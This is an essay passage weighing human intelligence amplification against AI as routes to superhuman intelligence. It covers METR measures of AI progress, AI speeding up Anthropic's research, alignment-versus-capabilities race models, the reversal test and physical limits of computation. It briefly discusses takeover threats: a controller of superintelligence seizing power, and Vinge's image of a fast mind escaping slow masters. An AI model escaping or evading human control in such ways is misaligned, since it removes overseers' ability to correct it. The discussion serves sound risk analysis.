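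Implants and other treatments for adults avoid this wait, but testing them would still be slow. Each attempt would need a volunteer, probably surgery, and months or years to see whether the volunteer could think better. Researchers would also have to distinguish real improvement from the effect of practice on the tests. Geneticists have an advantage because hundreds of thousands of people have already had their DNA read and taken cognitive tests. They can also test most of the missing cell biology in animals.

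AI developers get results much sooner. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. At one model every six weeks, about 200 would fit into a human generation. Most would be only slightly better than the last, so the count exaggerates AI's advantage, but the company can test and learn from each one. Some results come even sooner, since a computer can check the answer to a programming problem in seconds.

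Copying widens the gap between the two routes, because nothing in biology can multiply trained minds nearly as fast as AI models can be copied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold. That allows 25 times as many copies each year at the same level of ability. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. At these rates, AI research effort would double every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years. These figures extrapolate trends from early 2025, and extra copies are of little use until each can do worthwhile research.

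Investment in AI also pays off faster. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The companies can spend this revenue on more computing power. A company that sells embryo selection also earns money immediately, but it will be decades before any of the children can help with its research. The best-selling forms of IA are AI tools, and their profits mostly fund more AI.

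Fast cycles don't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the outcome also depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Good left that open, and Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic illustrated its importance by comparison with nuclear chain reactions. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process eventually dies out, after about 1,700 in total. If the average is 1.0006, the process can continue without limit. The difference is so small that a research team in the middle of the process could easily fail to notice which case it was in.

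### How close AI is

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. To find it, METR records how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave these figures:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
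| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

This is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every five months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, the upper edge of what the tasks can measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

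People may not trust a model that succeeds only half the time. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers only software and doesn't address reliability. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin pointed out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score them automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. The steep trend on these tasks is real, but it may not carry over to messier ones.

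OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that the gap is large. Its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which puts the length of real research task they could complete half the time at roughly three hours or less. A rival's model had reached 16 hours on METR's tasks five months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. It also fell behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Still, the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, so progress on real research is not slow, though it is slower than on the benchmark.

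The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

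This partly supersedes Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version of that report, the company's best guess was only slightly under two, and that the company thought this guess was more likely to be too high than too low. The two positions were therefore never far apart, and METR's interval still includes values well below two.

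The doubling is an uncertain estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica reported. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the present one look faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, though. In May, it concluded that the company's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

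In informal polls, staff at Anthropic estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, Infobae reported, but the estimate could be consistent with a doubling for the whole company. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the overall speed is 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12), or about twice what it was. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the overall speed would be only 2.2 times what it was. Further acceleration would have to come mainly from speeding up the other 45 per cent.

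Some of that work is choosing what to try. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR let six models spend up to $10,000 a run on speeding up a program that trains a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the program's running time from 45 minutes to under two. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made it only 1 to 1.5 per cent faster, while human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 per cent. Newer models may do better. According to a reply by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

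Forecasts depend on how long this remains true. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully design their own successors less than a year away, though he listed several ways the extrapolation could fail. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Automated AI research would not by itself be superhuman intelligence across nearly all cognitive work. It might lead there quickly, or the remaining problems might be much harder than the ones it had solved.

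### Whether amplification still has time

Benson-Tilsen thinks people are too confident that AI will get there soon. He accepts that AI has improved quickly, but attributes most of this to copying. In his view, humans used their general ability to think to produce a huge store of skills and knowledge, and models learned these without gaining much of the ability itself. That would explain why models need far more examples than people do and rarely come up with good new concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because a shortage of code never held that research back.

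If he is right, the trend should weaken where there is no human work to copy. The recent evidence is mixed. Models trained on problems with checkable answers can find solutions that nobody showed them, and Anthropic's pace has risen. But the slow progress on OpenAI's real tasks and the small gains on the training program fit his view fairly well.

Even long timelines leave the genetic route little room. Suppose that superhuman AI has the same chance of arriving in each year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. If that chance is p, the probability of still not having it after t years is (1 − p)^t:

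| Yearly chance of superhuman AI | Not here after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

Iterated selection would probably take about 30 years, perhaps ten to solve the biology and twenty for the children to grow up. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years, and the enhanced children would grow up first about one time in five. At 10 per cent a year, they would do so about one time in 25. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the genetic route would be almost useless if AI arrives within 15 years, but he argues that it is still worth speeding up because so few people work on it. If the yearly chance of AI is 5 per cent, shortening the genetic route from 50 years to 40 would raise its chance of coming first by about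 five percentage points.

Treatments for adults, if they worked, would have better odds of getting there first, because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. But Benson-Tilsen expects them to take decades as well, because nobody knows which change to make and each experiment is slow. He would expect faster progress only with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Emulation could also avoid the wait for children to grow up, but he thinks it would take longer than genetic engineering.

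A pause in AI development would help every form of IA that doesn't depend on better AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. A slowdown of a year or two would make little difference to IA that relies on children growing up, which takes twenty years. A pause that long would have to outlast several governments and probably include every country able to train leading models.

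Both Vinge and Yudkowsky doubted that such a pause could hold. Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yudkowsky argued, in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, that a determined and well-funded group can speed up a technology by itself, whereas stopping one usually takes everyone's cooperation. This favours Benson-Tilsen's strategy of speeding up IA over waiting for a ban on AI, but groups that want to speed up AI have the same advantage.

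### How the two routes speed each other up

The two routes also help each other. AI programs already trace neurons in brain maps and decode signals from implants. Better ones might find out how to give a stem cell the chemical marks of an egg, or identify which genetic variants actually affect the brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computational biology the most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, much less. AI could therefore shorten the ten years of biology in the example above, but not the twenty years of childhood. An AI system that could do most of that biology by itself would already be close to superhuman.

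AI also already gives people substantial help with their work. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before. When AI researchers use these tools, the gains go towards building better AI. Infobae reported that Anthropic's staff told METR they use the company's models mostly as assistants, and that research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through AI working alone.

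Most of that work still counts as IA by the removal criterion, because progress would drop sharply if the researchers left. So Vinge may have been right that amplification through computers and networks was the easier route. It has given ordinary researchers better tools, which they are using to build machines that require less human involvement, but it hasn't produced superhuman people.

Biological amplification would probably speed up AI too. If superhuman AI still hadn't arrived by 2060, a few thousand amplified people with IQs near 200 would be among those best able to build it. Some might choose not to, or might work on making it safe. But unless nearly all of them refrained from building it, amplified humans who came first might not stay ahead of AI for long.

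## Which route is safer to take first

Putting IA first would delay the dangers of AI without removing them. Supporters of this order hope that the people who eventually faced them would handle them better. Their main concern is existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, especially through a badly aligned AI.

### The case for amplifying humans first

Yudkowsky now makes this case with the researcher Nate Soares. In 2025 they published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they set out the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They believe that alignment is solvable but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it, and that a researcher's confidence in a solution is poor evidence that it works. Their case rests on four premises:

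1. Amplified humans would share the basic motives of other people.
2. Other people could follow their reasoning.
3. The gains would be modest and gradual.
4. Researchers somewhat abler than any so far might solve alignment, if they had years or decades to work on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". An AI developer has to instil concern for other people and then find out whether it worked, whereas a genetically amplified child would have a human brain and ordinary human feelings. But human motives also include ambition and envy, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They would start with visibly altruistic people, amplify them slowly and give their institution good incentives. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that humans have some chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

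Suppose one in a hundred amplified researchers would abuse their abilities, and screening catches nine in ten of them. A team of 1,000 would still include about one who would. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one such person could do alone. An embryo has no character yet to assess, so people amplified by genetic methods could be screened only after they grew up and applied for the work.

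The second premise is reasonable for modest gains in intelligence, because following an idea is much easier than finding it. Physics students learn relativity, although discovering it took someone of Einstein's ability. Someone slightly more intelligent than Einstein could probably still explain a theory to her colleagues, but this becomes less certain as the gap widens.

Gradual gains would give everyone time to notice problems, and nobody would have to stay sane while their mind grew a millionfold. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that amplification is too slow to win a race against AI companies, even with medical help from today's AI. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, so their case for amplification depends on that halt lasting for decades.

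The fourth premise has the least support. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold, and suggest that people slightly more intelligent than Einstein or von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalisations, until they expected an idea to work only when it would. But Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent much of his later life on a unified theory that never succeeded. If two of the ablest physicists in history lacked this self-knowledge, it would have to appear rather suddenly in people just above their level.

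### How Yudkowsky's position changed

Yudkowsky, by contrast, favored AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, his 2008 chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, he explained that he had considered both routes at the start of his career and chosen AI mainly because he didn't expect amplification to arrive in time. He also doubted that amplification was safer. Small changes in brain chemistry can trigger schizophrenia, he argued, so a mind far outside the usual human range might go mad. A malicious amplified human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He allowed that a kind human would start with a full set of moral feelings, but argued that engineers could design an AI from the beginning to improve itself safely, with precautions that evolution never gave the brain.

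He still thinks amplification is slow, and he and Soares still recommend only modest amounts of it. His view of the alternative has changed most. AI companies trained networks whose reasoning they don't understand, instead of designing their systems in the careful way he had hoped for. He and Soares now expect that if anyone builds superintelligence by such methods, everyone will die.

He also changed his mind about stopping AI. The old plan depended on one group solving a very hard engineering problem before anyone else built AI. The new plan begins with a shutdown, which requires the kind of universal cooperation that he considered in 2008 to be impossible to get.

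### The reversal test

Some people who think that higher intelligence would make the world worse may simply prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check for this status quo bias. One of its examples of the bias is a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of those with good service chose to keep it, and about 58 per cent of those with poor service chose to keep theirs. Fewer than 6 per cent in each group preferred what the other group had.

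The test applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks that raising it and lowering it would both be bad, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which any small move makes things worse. Such points are usually rare. On a scale with 100 positions and three peaks, a position chosen at random has a 3 per cent chance of being a peak. So the burden of proof shifts to the person defending the present level.

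Benson-Tilsen applies the test to existential risk. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof.

A rise and a fall in human intelligence might both be harmful if something has already moved us to a local optimum, as natural selection keeps the human heart about the right size for the body. Bostrom and Ord reject this explanation for intelligence because conditions have changed too much since the brain evolved, but society may have adapted to the brain instead. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of ways amplification might increase the danger from AI, Benson-Tilsen (2026) suggests that institutions have adjusted to people as they are now. A rapid change could therefore weaken whatever ability institutions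 have to control dangerous technology. This is an objection to fast change, and institutions could probably adapt to a slow one.

Another answer is that moving to a better level may cost more than it is worth. The United States has kept its old units of measurement partly for this reason. Bostrom and Ord reply that such costs come once, whereas the benefits of intelligence last. They support this with a thought experiment called the double reversal test:

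1. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain.
2. Doctors offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Nearly everyone would accept it.
3. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were.
4. Hardly anyone would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this.
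5. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without any poison, so that would have been good too.

The thought experiment is persuasive about the general benefits of intelligence, such as better medicine and fewer mistakes at work. It is less persuasive about existential risk, because people's intuitions about drinking water don't take into account the timing of a political fight over amplification. If a bitter fight happened in the years when superhuman AI became possible, it could distract governments, and a temporary harm could become permanent.

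The main weakness in Benson-Tilsen's version is its first line. Someone who thinks that intelligence speeds up AI research more than it speeds up alignment should expect less able researchers to reduce this particular risk, because AI would arrive later. She doesn't claim that the present level of intelligence is best, so the test doesn't count against her view. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about the philosopher Michael Sandel. He opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over their children, but he seems to think that parents already have too much, so his view may pass the test.

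Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Bostrom and Ord noted that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The test therefore supports a gain of five IQ points better than Benson-Tilsen's target of 205.

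### A race between two kinds of research

A simple model shows what amplification would have to do. Suppose that, at today's pace, superhuman AI needs 20 more years of work and alignment needs 30. Without amplification, AI arrives ten years too early. Now suppose that amplified researchers start work in year 10, when AI has 10 years of work left and alignment has 20. They multiply the pace of AI research by a and the pace of alignment research by b. AI then takes another 10/a years and alignment another 20/b, so alignment finishes first only if

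20/b < 10/a, or b > 2a

| AI research pace (a) | Alignment pace (b) | AI ready | Alignment ready | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Year 20 | Year 30 | AI |
| 2 | 2 | Year 15 | Year 20 | AI |
| 2 | 3 | Year 15 | Year 16.7 | AI |
| 2 | 5 | Year 15 | Year 14 | Alignment |
| 1 | 3 | Year 20 | Year 16.7 | Alignment |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Year 30 | Year 23.3 | Alignment |

If alignment research and AI capabilities research speed up equally, both reach their goals sooner but in the same order. This is why *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that alignment may still finish second.

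The required ratio also depends on when amplified researchers arrive. If they started today, alignment research would have to speed up 1.5 times as much as AI research. The ratio would rise to three if they started in year 15 and to six if they started in year 18, and after year 20 they would be too late.

Amplification that sped up AI research and alignment research equally would still help if governments could pause AI research while alignment research continued. The pause would have to last more than ten years without amplification, but only a little over five if amplification doubled the pace of both fields. But governments would also have to hold back AI researchers who were twice as productive.

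The model treats each problem as a fixed amount of work, which may not be true of alignment. Some of alignment's most important problems may appear only in very advanced systems, in which case it can't be finished before AI is nearly ready. Benson-Tilsen also points out that building an aligned superhuman AI requires most of the same advances as building a dangerous one.

### Which research would gain more

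Nobody has measured a or b, and Benson-Tilsen has argued for both sides. His first essay gives reasons to think that alignment would gain more from amplification. Few of the possible outcomes are good, and reaching one takes knowledge. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. An AI developer who only wants more power can try again after failing, whereas someone who needs the first superhuman AI to be safe may get only one attempt. A problem that allows only one attempt has to be solved by thinking, and amplification increases people's capacity to think.

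*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues the opposite, based on how AI research and alignment research work. AI researchers can run thousands of experiments to see what works. A new training method can be combined with many existing designs, so one good idea leads to others, and large numbers of people can work in parallel. Alignment researchers more often make progress by learning why an approach can't work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a famous open problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that whole families of methods must fail. A newcomer who doesn't know those results is likely to waste years on a method already ruled out.

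Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests don't measure well. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares raising only one ability to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Benson-Tilsen's first essay argues, however, that more intelligence should help with wisdom and judgement, because they are difficult mental tasks too. It probably helps somewhat, but Newton's alchemy suggests that the improvement can be small.

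These arguments matter most for the weaker kinds of amplification. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, AI research benefits from many people who are somewhat more able, whereas alignment gains an advantage only from a few who are extremely able. If so, ordinary embryo selection, which adds a few IQ points, would help AI research more than alignment, though the harm would be tiny.

Which route is safer also depends on where amplified people would choose to work. If they split between AI and alignment in the same proportions as researchers do now, both fields would grow by the same percentage, and the same one would still finish first. Money and prestige currently draw talented people towards AI despite public warnings. AI companies would probably recruit amplified people aggressively, and might also hurry to finish before amplified rivals could overtake them.

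Benson-Tilsen's first essay offers some reasons for hope. More capable researchers might understand the danger more vividly and stop, much as someone who understands exponential growth becomes alarmed after the first thousand cases of an epidemic. If many obviously brilliant people refused to build superhuman AI, others would find the warnings harder to dismiss. And if amplified scientists were already curing cancer, the public would have less reason to accept a dangerous shortcut. If enough people left AI research to halve its pace, alignment would need to speed up only slightly to finish first, as the last row of the table shows.

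But, as he admits, people readily believe claims their salaries depend on. AI companies also want profits and fear their rivals. On present evidence, b seems unlikely to be more than twice a unless governments restrained AI research separately.

### Who would be amplified

Vinge had hoped to find that IA was clearly safer, but he did not. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as a matter of life and death, even though losers today can often copy or join the winners. He suggested that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from predators.

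An AI built from nothing, in Vinge's sense, might also lack kindness, because human sympathy evolved too. A mind's ancestry doesn't guarantee how it will behave. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader suggested copying the brains of elephants, which don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. Today's AI systems aren't built from nothing, since they learn from human writing, which is full of rivalry and deception. They could pick up some of our worst habits without the feelings that usually restrain those habits in people.

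Vinge's worry about an elite is harder to dismiss. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that the first large group of amplified people might form a close community and make the same mistakes because its members learned from each other. The public might trust them too much and let them build AI. Parents who ignored warnings about amplification might also raise children who ignored warnings about AI.

Bostrom and Ord also applied the reversal test to unequal access. If it would be bad for the rich to become more intelligent, they asked, would it be good for them to suffer slight brain damage? And would it have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites had schools? These examples show that inequality alone is a weak reason to forbid a benefit. But both involve ordinary inequality, which is much less dangerous than an elite being able to build superhuman AI by itself.

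Benson-Tilsen proposes giving everyone access to amplification. He argues that a few amplified people could evade society's rules, but that amplifying most people would make the majority better at enforcing them. He also considers restricted access morally wrong and probably unworkable. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, imagine a carefully chosen team. This allows people to be screened for character, which open access rules out, but it concentrates power in a small elite, which open access prevents.

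AI carries a greater risk of concentrated power than amplification does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of the AI route. An amplified person can refuse an order or report her employer, whereas a company that owned an obedient superhuman AI could run millions of copies that would all follow its orders. Fear of concentrated power is therefore a poor reason to prefer AI, though it is a reason to distribute amplification widely.

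### Whether emulation would speed up AI

Emulation looks like a compromise between the two routes. *Superintelligence 27* gives three reasons for thinking it safer than AI, and a reply to each:

- We understand how human minds behave. But we would understand them less after someone edited them, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand.
- Emulations would inherit human values. But a copy could be accurate enough to do useful work and still miss some of those values, and humans often aren't very nice.
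- The change might be slower and easier to control. But a slow change would also make it more likely that several rival groups reached superintelligence together, which Bostrom considered dangerous.

His main warning was that scientists trying to copy a brain might learn enough of its principles to build neuromorphic AI, a machine that works partly like a brain but isn't a copy of anyone. It would have neither a human's values nor a design that its makers fully understood. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that anyone able to scan and upgrade a brain would have more than enough computing power and brain science to build an AI, so somebody would probably do that first.

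Even if emulation succeeded, AI would still follow, bringing its own risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If emulation carries a 10 per cent risk and emulated researchers then cut the risk from AI to 20 per cent, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the project produces neuromorphic AI first, with a 40 per cent risk, the total becomes 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.28, or 31 per cent, which is slightly worse than going straight to AI. A modest advantage from taking the emulation route first can therefore easily disappear.

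Bostrom's warning is probably weaker now than when he gave it. The leading AI systems were built by training on text, without detailed knowledge of any brain, so brain research is less likely to determine when superhuman AI arrives. Brain research could still supply something that present systems lack, such as the ability to learn from few examples.

### Better governance or help from AI

Critics of IA can also argue that there are more practical uses of the time. In the model, a law that cut the pace of AI research by slightly more than a third, starting today, would let alignment research finish first without any amplification. Amplified researchers who arrived in year 10 and left the pace of AI research unchanged would have to more than double the pace of alignment research to achieve the same result, and producing them would first require solving the biology of eggs and sperm.

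Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone knows how to keep such a law in force for a century. Large training runs are fairly easy to regulate because they use huge data centres, but researchers can explore new ideas on ordinary computers. He, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that smarter people would write better treaties. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that regulation depends heavily on explaining the danger and giving people time to accept it, and extra intelligence may not speed up that process much. If AI research accelerated while regulation didn't, researchers could eventually escape control, as tax evaders do when they outmatch the authorities.

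A reader of that essay also objected that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This suggests that intelligence does little to improve people's judgement about what matters most, although many may have considered the risk and decided that it was small or that they could do nothing about it.

Governance and amplification needn't compete, since geneticists and treaty negotiators do different work, but the order matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who disagree about amplification should first cooperate to stop frontier AI. By their account, amplification could do little unless frontier AI is stopped.

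The remaining alternative is to have AI systems do the alignment research. They are available now, so in the model they would need to speed up alignment only 1.5 times as much as AI research, rather than twice as much. But they have already sped up AI research, and they improve fastest on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly, and alignment has fewer of those. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solution was safe.

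The objection is too sweeping if researchers can divide alignment into small parts and check each one, as mathematicians can check the steps of a proof they couldn't have found. It also applies to amplified humans, because people who couldn't check a very difficult solution from an AI couldn't check an equally difficult one from an amplified researcher. They would have to trust her, and they would have better reason to trust her than to trust an AI only while her mind remained enough like theirs.

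## How far each route could go

How long other people could follow an amplified researcher depends partly on how far amplification can go, and AI raises the same question. Arguments about the limits of intelligence often mix up three things: how much computation physics allows, how much intelligence more computation adds, and how much that intelligence can achieve in the world. These limits are separate because a computer the size of the Moon could still run a useless program, and even a brilliant physicist needs experimental data to discover a new particle.

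### Faster, more numerous or better

Vinge called a mind like a human's but faster "weakly superhuman", and one that is better in kind "strongly superhuman". A weakly superhuman mind might never match a strongly superhuman one, but it could still be formidable. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would feel like almost two years to the prisoner, who could plan an escape within a few minutes of the masters' time. Vinge thought that much speculation about superintelligence describes only this faster kind of mind, though he found it hard to say what the stronger kind would be like.

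Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's chapter summary, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, describes the third form as a system at least as fast as a human mind but much more intelligent in quality. Speed corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity and quality to his strong superhumanity. Collectives fit less neatly, since Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a society of smaller minds itself.

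Having more researchers can make up for having less able ones only up to a point. Suppose a problem needs one key idea, and each researcher independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A thousand researchers will almost certainly succeed. If each has a chance of one in a billion, the thousand together have a chance of about one in a million. A thousand copies of one person would do worse still, because they would tend to miss the same things. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the Internet with advice from strong young players. He won, though the game was close.

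One objection is that better intelligence is only faster intelligence. A patient person with enough paper could work through any computer program by hand, so perhaps no machine can solve a problem that she couldn't. But at one step a second, she would need 32 million years to reproduce one second of a machine that performs 10^15 steps a second, and she could do it without understanding what she was calculating. The physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that there is no limit to what humans can understand.

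### How much computation physics allows

A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, and its neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, according to Shortform's *Superintelligence summary*. At 120 metres per second, a signal takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time, so a machine could fill several buildings and still pass signals from end to end faster than a brain does.

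The brain's energy supply is also limited. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that if neurons fired more than 3.1 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The supply can support no more than about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons firing at once. A well-fed person could power a larger brain, but doubling its volume would increase every dimension by 26 per cent, and signals would take correspondingly longer to cross it.

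These constraints rule out a biological brain that thinks a thousand times faster. We can infer much less from them about how well a brain could think at its present speed. People with IQs of 80 and 150 have brains of roughly similar size that run on roughly the same power, so the large difference in their intelligence must come mostly from how their brains are built. Nobody knows how much more intelligent a better-built brain of the same size could be.

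Engineers can give a machine more space and power. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 50 million brains. The machine needs chips, cooling and memory that can deliver data quickly enough, and in practice these run short long before physics imposes a limit. The best-known physical limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

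E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, so a machine with the brain's power supply could erase at most

20 / (2.87 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Comparing this with the brain requires an estimate of how much the brain computes. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The one he trusted most starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations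 a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

The room above the brain then depends on how many bits a machine erases in each operation:

| Assumption about each operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts | Compared with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| It erases one bit | 7 × 10^21 | 7 million times |
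| It works on 8-bit numbers | About 10^21 | 1 million times |
| It uses today's circuit designs for multiplication | About 10^19 | 10,000 times |

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that the brain's computing uses only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. It assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second and that each one erases 128 bits. That would take at least 2.37 watts, and the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. With Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, the same formula gives less than a thousandth of a watt. The two estimates use the same physics but different figures for how much the brain computes. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) supports the view that the brain uses far more than the minimum.

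Today's machines are also far from this limit. Switching one element in a modern computer takes about 10^-17 joules, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). That is roughly 3,500 times the minimum for erasing a bit, and each arithmetic operation needs many switches. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits of this kind as benchmarks far beyond current hardware. The limit isn't strict, because it applies only to erasing information. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, could in principle use less energy than the limit, though nobody knows when anyone could build a useful one.

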